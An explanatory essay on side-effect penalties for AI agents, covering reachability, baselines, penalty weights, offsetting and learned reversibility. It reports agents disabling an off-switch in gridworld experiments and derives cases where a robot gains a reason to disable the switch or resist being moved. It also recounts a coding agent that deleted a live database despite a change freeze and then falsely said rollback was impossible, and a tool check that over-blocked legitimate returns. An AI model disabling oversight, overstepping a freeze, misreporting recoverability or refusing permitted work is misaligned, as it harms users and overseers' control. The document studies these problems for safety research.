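A penalty changes what the robot does only if it is larger than the reward the robot gains from the penalized action. Suppose the detour around the vase reduces task reward by 2 points and $\beta$ is 3. Suppose the baseline is stepwise inaction, so the robot receives the penalty once, when the vase breaks. The robots then behave as follows.

| Robot | Penalty times 3 | What it does | $\beta$ needed to send it round |
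|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper | 0.60 | Walks through the vase | above 10 |
| Carrier | 2.38 | Goes round | above 2.5 |
| Slow mender | 0.23 | Walks through the vase | above 26 |
| Fast mender | 0.05 | Walks through the vase | above 127 |

Only the carrier goes round. With the unreachability penalty, the bumper would also go round because its penalty would be 3, but both menders would still walk through.

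This is a practical problem for anyone who upgrades an agent. A designer could tune $\beta$ on the carrier, find that 3 works, and then install an update that teaches it to mend vases in two steps. The penalty for breaking a vase would drop from 2.38 to 0.05, and the robot would start walking through vases even though the reward, the penalty formula and the weight were unchanged. Krakovna suggested on AXRP that designers would probably tune the weight in simulations similar to the environment where they plan to use the agent. By the same reasoning, the simulated agent should have the same abilities as the real one.

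The ceiling tells us how $\beta$ would have to grow. If avoiding the damage costs the agent $c$ points and it can get from any state to any other in $D$ steps, then $\beta$ has to satisfy at least

$$\beta\;>\;\frac{c}{1-\gamma_r^{\,D}}$$

For a cost of 2 points and a discount of 0.99, this gives:

| $D$ | Largest possible penalty | $\beta$ must exceed at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.634 | 3.2 |
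| 50 | 0.395 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 21 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 101 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 200 |

When $D$ is small compared with $1/(1-\gamma_r)$, which is 100 here, the ceiling is roughly $D(1-\gamma_r)$, so each halving of $D$ roughly doubles the weight the designer needs. Without discounting, the ceiling is zero and no weight is large enough.

This also makes the weight harder to interpret. Lindner and colleagues quote a suggestion by Turner and colleagues that it loosely expresses how misspecified the designer believes the task reward might be. The fast mender requires a weight fifty times as large as the carrier does, although the designer has no more reason to distrust the reward.

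### Why a larger weight may not help

Raising $\beta$ makes every side effect count more against the agent, including those the task requires. Suppose the robot has to make an omelette worth 50 points, and the vase stands on the way to the kitchen. None of the robots can unbreak an egg, so assume the penalty for breaking the eggs is 0.794 for all of them and adds to the penalty for the vase.

The carrier makes the omelette and goes round the vase at any $\beta$ between about 2.5 and 60. Above 60 it does nothing, because the penalty for breaking the eggs is too large. This useful range is narrower for the slow mender, from about 26 to 60. The fast mender has no useful range. It makes the omelette only when $\beta$ is below about 62, but it would need a $\beta$ above 127 to go round the vase, so it walks through the vase whenever it cooks. With these numbers, a useful range exists only for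 robots that need at least five steps to mend a vase.

Krakovna's default advice, which she called ad hoc, was to start with a high weight and lower it until the agent starts doing something. She hoped the agent would become useful before it became unsafe, and said that a range of weights achieved this in the box environment, but she warned that a designer might skip over that range. Lindner and colleagues also object that, with a fixed step size, tuning can go straight from a weight at which the agent does nothing to one at which it is unsafe. With the slow mender, for example, a designer who started at 100 and divided by five would see the agent do nothing at 100 and break the vase at 20, and would not discover that 40 would have worked.

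Smaller steps wouldn't help with the fast mender, because it has no range that is both safe and effective. Naiff and Goel note that the method relies on a smooth transition from "safe and ineffective" to "harmful and effective", with a safe and effective range in between. They add that people may misjudge where the safe range ends, because people may miss long-term effects that the agent foresees.

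Lindner and colleagues describe a similar failure in a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Because the penalty is the same for toxic and harmless waste, a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one risks a toxic release. The fast mender's penalty does differ between the eggs and the vase, but it is so much smaller for the vase that the designer can't protect one without giving up the other.

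### Does discounting solve the problem?

The figures support Krakovna's reply to Filan that, with discounting, an agent still receives a penalty for breaking something that takes time to mend. With a discount factor of 0.99, both agents that can mend the vase are penalized for breaking it, whereas without discounting neither would be.

But the amounts are small. The fast mender's penalty is 0.016 for breaking the vase and would be 0.002 for carrying it from the table to the shelf, since the only loss is that the table is now one step away. Breaking a vase therefore adds about eight times as much penalty as moving one for the fast mender, and about 400 times as much for the carrier.

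When $\beta$ is 3, no discount would make either mender go round the vase. A steeper discount makes each step of mending count for more, but it also makes the intact states less reachable from the baseline state, so there is less reachability to lose. The slow mender's penalty peaks at 0.61, when $\gamma_r$ is about 0.76, and the fast mender's peaks at 0.38, when $\gamma_r$ is about 0.48. Multiplied by $\beta$, these come to 1.84 and 1.13, both below the 2 points that an agent loses by taking the detour.

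Krakovna's reply therefore settles whether the agent receives any penalty for a reversible break, but not whether the penalty is large enough. That depends on the weight, which has to be chosen for an agent with particular abilities.

### The time a thing stays broken

Discounting measures how long the agent would need to restore the vase if it started now. The vase's owner is more likely to care about how long the vase actually stays broken. These can be very different, because reachability describes what the agent could do, whether or not it will do it. If the fast mender leaves the pieces on the floor for a month, the penalty for breaking the vase is still 0.016. (Under the initial inaction baseline it would pay that amount again at every step, and whether this gives it a reason to mend the vase is a separate matter.)

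Even a prompt repair can come too late for the people affected. Suppose a robot taking a short cut through a wall cuts the power cable to someone's heating, and it can splice the cable in two steps. A reachability penalty covers some of the consequences if the state description includes them and the agent foresees them. If the pipes freeze and burst and the robot can't mend pipes, the states with sound pipes become unreachable and the penalty rises. But if the occupants are only cold for a night and everything can be back as it was by morning, their discomfort makes no state harder to reach and adds nothing to the penalty.

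The gap between the penalty and the harm also widens as the agent gets faster. If something stays broken for $T$ steps and each step does harm $h$ to the people affected, the total harm is $hT$, but neither $h$ nor $T$ appears in the penalty. The ability to repair it faster lowers the penalty even if the agent never uses that ability, but it lowers the harm only if $T$ falls.

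## If the agent could undo the damage, does it have a reason to do so?

An agent that can undo its damage has a reason to do so only under some versions of the penalty, depending on the discount and the baseline. A robot that can mend a vase it broke gets a smaller penalty because of that ability, even if it never mends the vase. The task reward usually gives it no reason to make the repair, because the task doesn't require an intact vase.

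### Three versions of the penalty

The vase calculations in this section are derived from the published definitions. They use the same four robots as before, with a reachability discount of 0.99 and a penalty weight of 3 unless stated otherwise.

Without discounting, neither mender is penalized for breaking the vase, so mending it doesn't reduce their penalty. The bumper and the carrier are penalized, but they can't mend it. An agent's own actions never increase the set of states it can reach, because if it can reach some state $s$ from its next state, it can already reach $s$ from its current state by going through the next one. So if the baseline state stays the same and only losses count, no repair can reduce an undiscounted penalty, which can only rise or stay level over time.

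With discounting and the stepwise inaction baseline, the slow mender receives a penalty of about 0.23 when the vase breaks. From then on, the baseline includes the broken vase, because doing nothing leaves it broken, so the robot receives no further penalty for leaving it that way. Mending the vase doesn't cancel the earlier penalty. If the penalty counts gains in reachability as well as losses, mending adds about another 0.23, because it raises the reachability of the intact states by as much as the break lowered it.

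With discounting and the initial inaction baseline, the penalty always compares the current state with a world where the vase was never broken, so the robot receives a penalty at every step until the vase is whole again.

| Robot | Penalty per step | Vase left broken for 100 steps | Vase mended at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper | 0.60 | 60 | cannot mend |
| Carrier | 2.38 | 238 | cannot mend |
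| Slow mender | 0.23 | 23 | at most 2.3 |
| Fast mender | 0.05 | 4.7 | at most 0.09 |

The last column is an upper limit because the penalty may fall during the repair if the state description includes the repair's progress.

Here the menders do have a reason to mend, and its strength depends on how much time is left. If the robot also loses 1 point of task reward for each step it spends on repair, the slow mender gains by mending only if the episode has more than about 54 steps to run, and the fast mender only if it has more than about 44. A robot that breaks a vase shortly before the end of its task therefore has no reason to mend it. The two thresholds are close because the slow mender loses more task reward by repairing the vase, but also incurs a higher penalty for each step it leaves the vase broken.

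The initial baseline also affects whether the menders break the vase. With 100 steps left, the slow mender would now rather lose 2 points on the detour than lose up to 2.3 and also do the work of mending. The fast mender still walks through the vase if the repair would lose it less than about 1.9 points, but then it stops and mends the vase.

### The open door

Krakovna changed her mind about the stepwise baseline because it doesn't reward an agent for repairing damage. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem in their 2020 paper on future tasks, using the example of an agent that has to go from a house to a store.

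The agent has to open the door to leave the house. Once outside, it can close the door or leave it open. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. The agent can reach the store either way, but the desired behaviour is to close the door before going there.

With the stepwise baseline, the agent looks ahead by simulating what would happen if it did nothing further. When it opens the door, it compares a simulation in which the door stays open and the wind breaks the vase with one in which the door stays closed and the vase stays whole. The agent is penalized for the difference immediately, and the penalty is the same whether or not it then closes the door. Once it is outside, doing nothing would leave the door open and let the vase break, so the broken vase has become the default outcome. Leaving the door open now adds no further penalty, and the agent goes to the store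 without closing it.

The initial baseline is a world where the agent never left the house and the vase is whole, so the agent has a reason to close the door. Suppose the agent is the carrier, the store is 20 steps away, and the vase breaks as soon as the agent leaves. Leaving the door open would add about 48 points in penalties over the journey, while closing it would take one extra step.

On AXRP, Krakovna went further than the paper and said that the stepwise baseline would penalize closing the door. That penalty is almost zero if only losses count. If gains count too, the carrier is penalized about 2.4 for opening the door and about 2.4 again for closing it, because saving the vase also departs from what would have happened by default.

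*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020; Vika is Krakovna's forum name) gives a version with higher stakes. A car must accelerate to reach its destination, and after that it keeps a constant speed by default. Further along the road there is a red light, and a pedestrian is crossing. When the agent accelerates, it is penalized for the predicted collision. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to brake under the stepwise baseline.

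Part of the problem is that the simulations assume the agent will do nothing after its current action. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent considering a jump can't include its own landing in such a simulation. They suggest simulating what the agent would do next, for example by following its current policy. In the door example, an agent that planned to close the door would then get only a small penalty for opening it. But this wouldn't make the agent follow its plan. Once it is outside, closing the door still brings no reward, so an agent that reconsiders at every step would leave the door open, having already received the smaller penalty.

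### The vase on the conveyor belt

The initial baseline has the opposite fault. It can lead an agent to undo things that people wanted done, as when the agent rescues the vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back. Researchers call it "offsetting" when an agent reverses the effects of its own earlier actions.

In the 2019 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent earned 50 points for taking the vase off the belt in a 20-step episode. This left it a few steps away from the baseline state, in which the vase was broken. With discounting, the agent received a small penalty for that distance at every step, which it could end by putting the vase back. On a scale where 0 means the agent put the vase back and 1 means it left the vase safe, agents with the discounted relative reachability penalty scored 0, and agents with no side-effect penalty scored 0.98.

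The slow mender repairs the vase it broke for the same reason that this agent destroys the vase it saved. Each agent is penalized for every step that the world differs from the baseline, and each can end the penalty by restoring the baseline. The formula does not distinguish between differences the designer wanted and those the designer didn't.

When the 2019 paper came out, Krakovna saw the conveyor belt example as a clear argument for the stepwise baseline, which removes every incentive for offsetting. By 2020 she and her co-authors had concluded that some offsetting is desirable, and they recommended the initial baseline. They distinguished effects that are part of the objective from effects that are only a means to it. The agent should close the door it opened to get to the store, since opening it was only a means, but it should not undo the rescue of the vase, which is the objective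 of that task.

### Can the task reward tell the two apart?

Krakovna and colleagues propose to leave this distinction to the task reward. The designer would give the agent 1 point for every step in which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for taking it off the belt. The agent would then lose reward by putting the vase back. On this view, the task reward defines what the agent should achieve, and the penalty is only for what it should avoid. The agent still keeps the vase safe only if the point it earns per step is more than the penalty it incurs per step.

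On AXRP, Krakovna admitted that the original reward had been badly designed. In her first version of the environment, the agent kept putting the vase back on the belt so that it could take it off and collect the reward again. She stopped this by changing the layout so that the agent could not catch up with a vase it had put back.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to the proposal. First, the states that follow a completed task can have harmful side effects, and a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it ignore those effects. Second, many tasks have no point of completion, and the agent earns reward as it goes along. Third, an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a new reason to avoid being shut down. They conclude that offsetting remains an unsolved problem.

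Filan made the related point that a cure for cancer is valuable because of what people do with their longer lives, and a designer can't list all of that in a reward function. Yet with the initial baseline, every one of those consequences is a difference from the world in which the agent did nothing. Krakovna agreed that this was hard and said she had no good answer. She was also unhappy with how the initial baseline behaves over long periods, because it compares a continuously running agent with a world where the agent has been idle all along, and that world becomes less and less relevant.

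One suggestion, which Krakovna called "hacky", is to restart the baseline whenever the agent completes a task or earns a reward. This would protect the rescued vase, because the baseline would restart with the vase safe. But it would also remove the agent's reason to repair anything it broke on the way. If the slow mender breaks a vase five steps before finishing its task, it loses about 1.1 points over those five steps. The penalty then stops because the baseline restarts with the vase already broken.

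Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would leave alone whatever follows from reaching its goal and remain free to undo everything else. This gives the right answer in both examples, because the intact vase follows from the rescue, while the open door doesn't follow from being at the store. It is less clear that the proposal works for a case discussed on AXRP, in which an agent builds a nuclear power plant and should clean up the resulting pollution. If the goal is a running plant and running it causes the pollution, then the pollution follows from the goal just as the electricity does, and the agent would leave both alone under this rule. Lindner and colleagues also acknowledge that the proposal covers only tasks with a definite goal state.

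### If the agent is no longer there

An agent with a good reason to repair something may not get the chance, because its owner may switch it off, move it to another building or give it a different job. The reachability calculation normally assumes that the agent stays on, remains where it is and starts the repair immediately.

A designer could include the risk of shutdown in the agent's model. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance at each step that somebody switches the robot off for good. The slow mender then has only a 60 per cent chance of finishing a ten-step repair, even if it starts immediately. In the reachability formula, this risk acts as a steeper discount, $0.99\times0.95$ instead of 0.99. If we leave out the states in which the robot is off, the penalty for breaking the vase rises from 0.23 to about 1.05.

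However, reachability is a maximum over everything the agent could do, including interfering with its off-switch. If the slow mender can disable the switch in one step, its best way to restore the vase is to do that first and then mend the vase without the risk of being switched off. The penalty for breaking the vase then drops from 1.05 to about 0.27, even if the robot would never disable the switch.

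Moving the robot, by contrast, can give it a reason to stay behind. Suppose its owner was always going to move it to another building, so that the robot is gone in the baseline world too. Once it can't get to the vase, the robot is in a similar position to the bumper, which can do nothing useful with an intact vase or a broken one. Under the initial baseline, if it leaves the vase broken, it incurs a penalty of 0.60 a step and has no way to stop it. If it resists the move and mends the vase, it incurs no penalty, provided that only losses count.

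If the penalty also counts gains in ability, the robot is penalized about 1.2 per step if it goes and leaves the vase broken, and about 2.4 per step if it stays and mends it. Staying is penalized more because it gives the robot abilities that it doesn't have in the baseline world. The robot therefore has a reason to go, so the vase stays broken.

A robot can lose its reason to repair a vase when it gets a new job, even if it stays in the same place. If the new job begins a new episode, the baseline starts from the room as it is then, with the vase already broken. Krakovna and colleagues account for future jobs in their future-task method, but they assume that the same agent will do the next job in the same place. If a person or another robot takes over, the first robot's ability to mend the vase doesn't help them.

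### The off-switch experiment

Turner and colleagues built a gridworld to test whether an agent would let itself be switched off. The episode ends before the agent can reach its goal unless it disables the off-switch within two steps. Ideally, the agent leaves the switch alone and fails at its task.

In this world, Krakovna and colleagues tested agents with the initial inaction baseline. The agents disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses and left it alone when it also counted gains.

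The table below combines these results for relative reachability with those from the conveyor belt. The mending column comes from the derivations above. All four versions use the initial inaction baseline.

| Version | Reason to mend a vase it broke | Puts the rescued vase back | Disables the off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted, losses only | No | No | Yes |
| Undiscounted, all changes | No | Yes | No |
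| Discounted, losses only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Discounted, all changes | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the four versions produces the desired behaviour in every column. Both versions that lead the agent to repair damage also lead it to put the rescued vase back on the belt, and counting gains to protect the off-switch doesn't change that.

The off-switch result has several limits and seems to depend on details of the set-up. Krakovna and colleagues have no results for the stepwise baseline in this world because their method for computing the simulations assumes a deterministic environment. They note that the pattern doesn't hold in another off-switch gridworld, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. With the starting state as baseline, their agents left the switch alone under every penalty, but in tests by Turner and colleagues, an agent with a starting-state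 version of the attainable utility penalty disabled it.

Turner and colleagues tested the stepwise baseline using attainable utility. Their agents left the switch alone if the penalty counted all changes and the agents looked several steps ahead, but agents that looked only one step ahead disabled it. Suppose the auxiliary goal is to stay on, with a discount of 0.996. Staying on forever is then worth 250, so the penalty for disabling the switch should be about that large. But an agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch on the next, so a one-step comparison treats it as able to stay on in both cases and gives a penalty of only 1. As with the unmended vase, the calculation is based on what the agent could still do rather than what would happen.

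Neither group gave its agents anything to repair in this world, so the experiments don't show whether an agent that had broken something would resist being switched off until it had fixed the damage.

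## How does the agent know that an effect can be undone?

The agent usually has to estimate from experience what it can undo, and it can overestimate or underestimate this. It also needs a rule for when a restored object counts as the original, because a vase that has been glued back together is not exactly as it was before it broke.

### Starting with no known routes

In the relative reachability experiments, Krakovna and colleagues had their agents build up the reachability function as they explored. At first, every state has reachability 1 from itself and 0 from every other state. Each time the agent moves from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, the algorithm joins the new step to the routes it already has. If the agent knows a way from $x$ to $s_t$ and a way from $s_{t+1}$ to $y$, it now has a way from $x$ to $y$. The paper describes this "shortest path update" in words. Written out, it amounts to

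$$R(x;y)\;\leftarrow\;\max\bigl(R(x;y),\;R(x;s_t)\,\gamma_r\,R(s_{t+1};y)\bigr)$$

The agent doesn't have to see a whole repair from start to finish. If it has glued half of a broken vase together on one occasion and finished a half-glued vase on another, the algorithm combines the two steps into a complete repair.

An untried repair therefore counts as impossible, but so does anything the agent hasn't yet learned to do with an intact vase, and this can make a new agent less careful. The slow mender from the vase example shows how. (The calculations with vases and buckets in this section are derivations. They use a discount of 0.99, a penalty weight of 3, the stepwise baseline and a detour that costs 2 points, unless stated otherwise.)

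| What the slow mender has learned so far | Penalty for a break | Times 3 | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that vases break | 0.2 | 0.60 | Walks through the vase |
| Also how to carry a vase | 0.794 | 2.38 | Goes round |
| Also how to mend a vase | 0.076 | 0.23 | Walks through the vase |

The robot goes round the vase only in the middle stage. Doing so keeps it in that stage, because it never has any broken pieces to practise repairing. Random exploration can move it out of that stage.

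The update assumes a deterministic world, so it treats a method that has worked once as one that always works. Suppose gluing takes one step and works one time in a hundred. After the first success, the algorithm records a reachability of 0.99. The correct figure is 0.50 if the robot can keep trying, and about 0.01 if a failed attempt ruins the pieces. Later failures don't correct the error, because the update can only raise a reachability.

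Krakovna and colleagues gave the agents a perfect model of what would happen if the agents did nothing, so the baseline state was always correct and they had to learn only the routes between states from experience.

### The arrow of time

A record of routes needs an entry for every pair of states, which is impractical in a large world. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, tried a cheaper signal. Vases break far more often than they mend themselves, so a state with more broken vases probably comes later. They trained a neural network to give each state a number $h(s)$ that rises, on average, as time passes, with a second term in the training objective to stop $h$ from growing without limit. The side-effect penalty for a step is then

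$$\beta\,\max\bigl(h(s_{t+1})-h(s_t),\,0\bigr)$$

Moving about a room and moving back are equally common, so $h$ should stay level. An irreversible step should raise it.

In a test on a seven-by-seven grid where a vase disappears when the agent steps on it, $h$ jumped each time the agent broke a vase and stayed level as it walked around. The jumps were roughly equal, so each further vase adds about as much as the first, whereas under relative reachability each one adds less. In Sokoban, $h$ rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall.

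The result depends on who gathered the data. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. In the records of a kintsugi workshop, broken vases come first and whole ones later, so $h$ might be higher for whole vases than for broken ones. Ideally, they would have averaged over all possible policies, most of which never mend anything, but this isn't feasible. They instead used a policy that picks actions at random, reasoning that random actions won't produce a skilled repair.

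We can work out the size of this effect from the exact solution that they derive for small worlds. Suppose the policy breaks a whole vase with probability $b$ at each step and mends a broken one with probability $m$, and that half the runs start with a whole vase. For long runs, with a penalty on the size of $h$, the solution gives

$$h(\text{broken})-h(\text{whole})\;\propto\;\frac{b-m}{b+m}$$

If the policy breaks vases ten times as often as it mends them, the fraction is 0.82. If it does both equally often, the fraction is 0, and breaking a vase incurs no penalty. The fraction is negative for the kintsugi workshop. The formula depends only on how often the policy mends vases, so an agent that can mend them quickly but never does incurs the same penalty as a carrier that can't.

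An estimate made with a random policy doesn't depend on the agent's skill, but it still depends on which actions the agent can take. In a version of Sokoban with a pull move, a random policy would sometimes pull boxes away from walls, so $h$ would probably rise less when a box reached a wall.

### Which came first?

In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) objected that an agent acting at random may never reach the interesting parts of a complex world. They wanted to learn reversibility while the agent learned its task. They defined an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability, under any policy, of returning to the state the agent just left. This is the undiscounted reachability of the old state from the new one, averaged over the possible new states.

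Whether an effect can be undone is hard to compute, so one method trains a network on an easier problem. The network receives two observations from the same run, in random order, and estimates the probability that the first one shown came earlier. If the probability is close to 0 or 1, the method treats the change from the earlier observation to the later one as irreversible. A probability near one half means that the agent must have moved between the two in each direction about equally often.

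One version of their method penalizes steps that seem irreversible. Another blocks them, drawing new actions from the policy until one is reversible enough. They tested both in a small world with a stone path across a lawn, where the agent spoils any grass it steps on. The penalized agent learned to keep to the path. The agent with blocking learned the task more slowly but never stepped on the grass during training. In Sokoban, the penalty helped an existing learning algorithm solve all 1,000 levels in a set, and the estimates closely matched the true reversibility of moves. Some moves were hard to judge. For example, undoing one push against a wall took at least 17 moves.

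This estimate also depends on the policy. Grinsztajn and colleagues warn that if an agent always visits one state before another, the network will probably learn that order even if going back would be easy. To avoid this, they rely on the agent's policy changing as it learns and staying partly random.

The method also has a proven guarantee, but it is weak for long repairs. If the policy takes every action with probability at least about $\rho$, then the estimated reversibility of an action that the agent could undo in $K$ steps is at least $\rho^K/2$. For a robot that chooses at random among four actions, that minimum is 0.03 for a two-step repair and about 0.0000005 for a ten-step repair. In the lawn experiment, the method blocked any action with an estimate below 0.2. Despite the guarantee, the method could therefore still treat a broken vase as permanent for both menders.

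The three methods give very different weight to a rare repair. Once the agent has made a repair, the shortest-path update treats it as fully able to do so again. The arrow of time and the ordering network depend on how often repairs happen in the data, so a single repair among a thousand breaks hardly changes them. Reachability is defined by the best that the agent could do, so the shortest-path update is closer to the definition, but it is also the method most prone to errors caused by luck.

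### What the two errors cost

The penalty for breaking something is too small if the agent overestimates its ability to repair the damage, and too large if it underestimates that ability.

| Robot | Error in its estimate | Penalty it incurs, times 3 | Correct penalty, times 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Includes a two-step repair it can't make | 0.05 | 2.38 | Breaks the vase for good |
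| Fast mender | Leaves out the repair it can make | 2.38 | 0.05 | Goes round and loses 2 points |

The first error is worse here because the agent finds out too late. It walks through the vase, tries to mend it and fails. By then, the stepwise baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent never incurs the rest of the penalty. Under the initial inaction baseline, the penalty rises to 2.38 per step once the agent corrects its estimate, but the agent can't reduce it.

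The second error protects the vase, but it can also be harmful. If the fast mender has already broken a vase and doesn't know that it can mend it, the pieces stay on the floor. Under the initial inaction baseline, the agent then keeps incurring a penalty of 2.38 points per step for damage it could repair in two steps. The error can also stop an agent from doing useful work. For example, a cleaning robot may avoid moving chairs if it doesn't know it can put them back.

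An agent that is unsure of its ability may be less careful than we would expect. Suppose a robot might be a carrier or a fast mender, and it averages its reachabilities over the two possibilities. If it gives probability $p$ to being able to mend, the penalty for breaking the vase is $0.794-0.778p$. With a penalty weight of 3, the robot goes round the vase only if $p$ is below about 0.16. A robot that is 20 per cent sure it can mend the vase therefore walks through it, and if its confidence is accurate, the vase stays broken four times out of five. Raising the weight to 10 moves the limit to about 0.76. A designer who worries more about effects the robot wrongly believes it can undo could use a deliberately low estimate of reachability from the actual state, but the robot would then more often avoid effects it could undo.

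### Do language-model agents know what they can undo?

Language-model agents that call software tools can delete files or cancel bookings by mistake. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent then told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work, but it did. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post that the agent had called a rollback "impossible in this case" and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. According to a description quoted by The Stack, the rollback feature covered "any database changes".

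Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted the data. Lemkin is the source for what the agent said about the rollback, and he told Fortune that he should have challenged it. Although no reachability penalty was in use, the case is an example of an agent underestimating, or at least understating, what could be undone. The agent made its claim after the deletion, so we can't tell whether it had considered a rollback beforehand. If it had already thought the deletion would be permanent, a reachability penalty would have been too large and might have prevented the deletion.

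There is little systematic evidence on how accurately language models judge reversibility. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested checks that decide whether to allow an agent's tool calls. Their own check uses a handwritten list of which tools can reverse which others. Before a call that would change something, it looks for a sequence of calls that would undo the change, and gives the sequence the score of its weakest step. If it finds no sequence, or the score is below 0.8, it refuses the call. They compared this with a check in which a language model reviews each call.

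The agents handled simulated customer requests for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Testing six models on each business gave 18 comparisons. The handwritten list led to higher task scores than the language-model check in eight of them, including all six for the airline. It also led to higher scores than no check in eight of the 18. For the shop, the list often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately request.

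These scores measure how well the agents did their tasks, not whether either check was right about reversibility. One result makes it doubtful that judging reversibility raised them. One model's score rose by 0.080 when the airline check had the full list, and by 0.087 when the check could find no way to undo anything and so refused almost every change. Kang and colleagues conclude that they have not shown a benefit beyond that of refusing more often.

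In *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint from the company Two Much Labs, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) used AI help to label 536 tools on a five-level scale from "no effect" to "irreversible". Sufi then reviewed a sample and rated 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Sufi's ratings matched the first label for 75 tools, while 67 tools were rated harder to undo and six easier. AI-assisted judgements of the same tool can therefore differ widely, but these counts don't measure accuracy, because the review wasn't independent and some of the disagreement was about what counts as an effect. For one browser tool, the AI system proposed "no effect" because it had missed that the tool could write to a file.

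They also ran some of the undo procedures. When they closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a simple text box and then reopened it, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. The set-ups differed in other ways, so the browser may not be the only cause. Even so, the result shows that the same call to close a tab can be reversible in one setting and irreversible in another. This counts against the view in *Revisable by Design* (2026) that the share of reversible actions in a task is fixed by the agent's tools and known before the task begins.

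### When a restored thing counts as the original

The results of some of these tests depended on what counted as the old state. Git, a program that tracks versions of files, has a standard way to undo a saved change. Waghmare and Sufi found that this method restored the files but could lose the record that the user was in the middle of merging two versions. Someone who checked only the files would miss that loss.

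Restoring the old state can also be a mistake. In another test, an agent edited a file and then another writer edited it too. Putting back a saved copy of the original file erased the other writer's work in all eight cases. A method that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. Putting back the saved copy would count as a full restoration if the baseline were the starting state, but not if it were inaction, because the other writer's edit would be there if the agent had done nothing.

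Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, argued that no physical description can settle what counts as the same state. In his example, a robot has to cross a shallow pool with a bucket of water at its edge. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. The fastest route is to run straight through, knocking the bucket into the pool. If people care only about having a bucketful of water, the robot can undo this by refilling the bucket from the pool. Undoing it is hard if they need the exact balance of salts for an industrial process, and impossible if the bucket held the last bathwater of somebody's late husband.

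Armstrong concluded that a measure of reversibility has to include some information about human preferences. Going round the bucket just in case doesn't solve the problem, because almost everything an agent does is irreversible in some respect that somebody could care about, and an agent that avoided all such changes could do almost nothing.

Turner rejected this framing, replying that attainable utility isn't concerned with literal reversibility. He said a reasonably farsighted agent would go around the bucket anyway, because kicking it changes how well the agent could pursue most goals. He saw the aim as stopping the agent from catastrophically taking power away from people, so that they can still get it to do what they want. Armstrong answered that an agent sometimes has to kick the bucket, and that only human preferences distinguish those cases from the ones where it must not.

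Krakovna restated the objection, in what Armstrong called an excellent summary, as the claim that a measure with no information about human values can't account for whether the water is valuable. She suggested two ways to supply that information. If the robot is on its way to put out a fire, the designer can lower the penalty weight so that the robot may kick the bucket. If the water matters, the designer can give more weight to the states or auxiliary goals that involve it. The agent might infer those weights from how people have arranged the world. Armstrong agreed, since he had claimed only that the measure needs some human preferences, not all of them.

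Turner's reply is reasonable if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, since few people would call a spilled bucket a catastrophe. But it doesn't answer Armstrong's point about ordinary side effects. The robot should treat the three buckets differently, even though they can look the same to it.

A commenter called michaelcohen suggested a partial solution. For most goals, a new bucket of water with the same salts is as good as the old one, so by kicking the bucket the agent loses roughly the time and resources it needs to make the mixture again. Attainable utility would then protect a mixture more if it is hard to replace, without needing any information about people. This works better for the factory than for the bathwater. It also brings back the dependence on ability, because a robot with a well-stocked chemistry bench can replace the mixture easily.

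### Choosing the distance

The version of reachability that gives partial credit for getting close makes this choice explicit. In the appendix to the relative reachability paper, Krakovna and colleagues define it as

$$R_\delta(x;y)=\max_\pi\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(1-\gamma_r)\,\gamma_r^{\,t}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-\delta(s_t^\pi,\,y)}\bigr]$$

Here $s_t^\pi$ is the state the agent is in after following policy $\pi$ for $t$ steps from $x$, and $\delta$ is the distance from the target. The sum averages the similarity $e^{-\delta}$ over time, with more weight on earlier steps. Without discounting, the formula gives the highest similarity the agent can maintain in the long run. If $\delta$ is 0 for identical states and infinite for all others, the formula reduces to ordinary reachability, provided the agent can stay in the target state.

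Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of $\delta$ open, and their experiments use exact reachability. The bucket example shows how much the penalty depends on that choice. Suppose one robot can refill the bucket in five steps, and a second can also correct the salts by step 50. An empty bucket is infinitely far from a full one. The unreachability penalty for kicking the bucket is then as follows.

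| What the distance takes into account | Robot that can refill | Robot that can also correct the salts |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of water | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Amount and salts (wrong salts are at distance 1) | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Every molecule | 1 | 1 |

The second robot's extra skill matters only in the middle row. If only the amount counts, both robots can restore the bucket by refilling it, and if every molecule counts, neither can restore it.

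The same thing happens in the nine-state version of the vase example, in which the robots can tell a glued vase from one that was never broken. Let $\delta$ be the distance between a glued vase and an unbroken one in the same place, and let all other distances be infinite. Without discounting, the relative reachability penalties for breaking the vase are

$$\text{Carrier: }\tfrac49\bigl(1+e^{-\delta}\bigr)\qquad\text{Mender: }\tfrac49\bigl(1-e^{-\delta}\bigr)$$

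| $\delta$ | Carrier | Either mender |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a glued vase is as good as new) | 0.89 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
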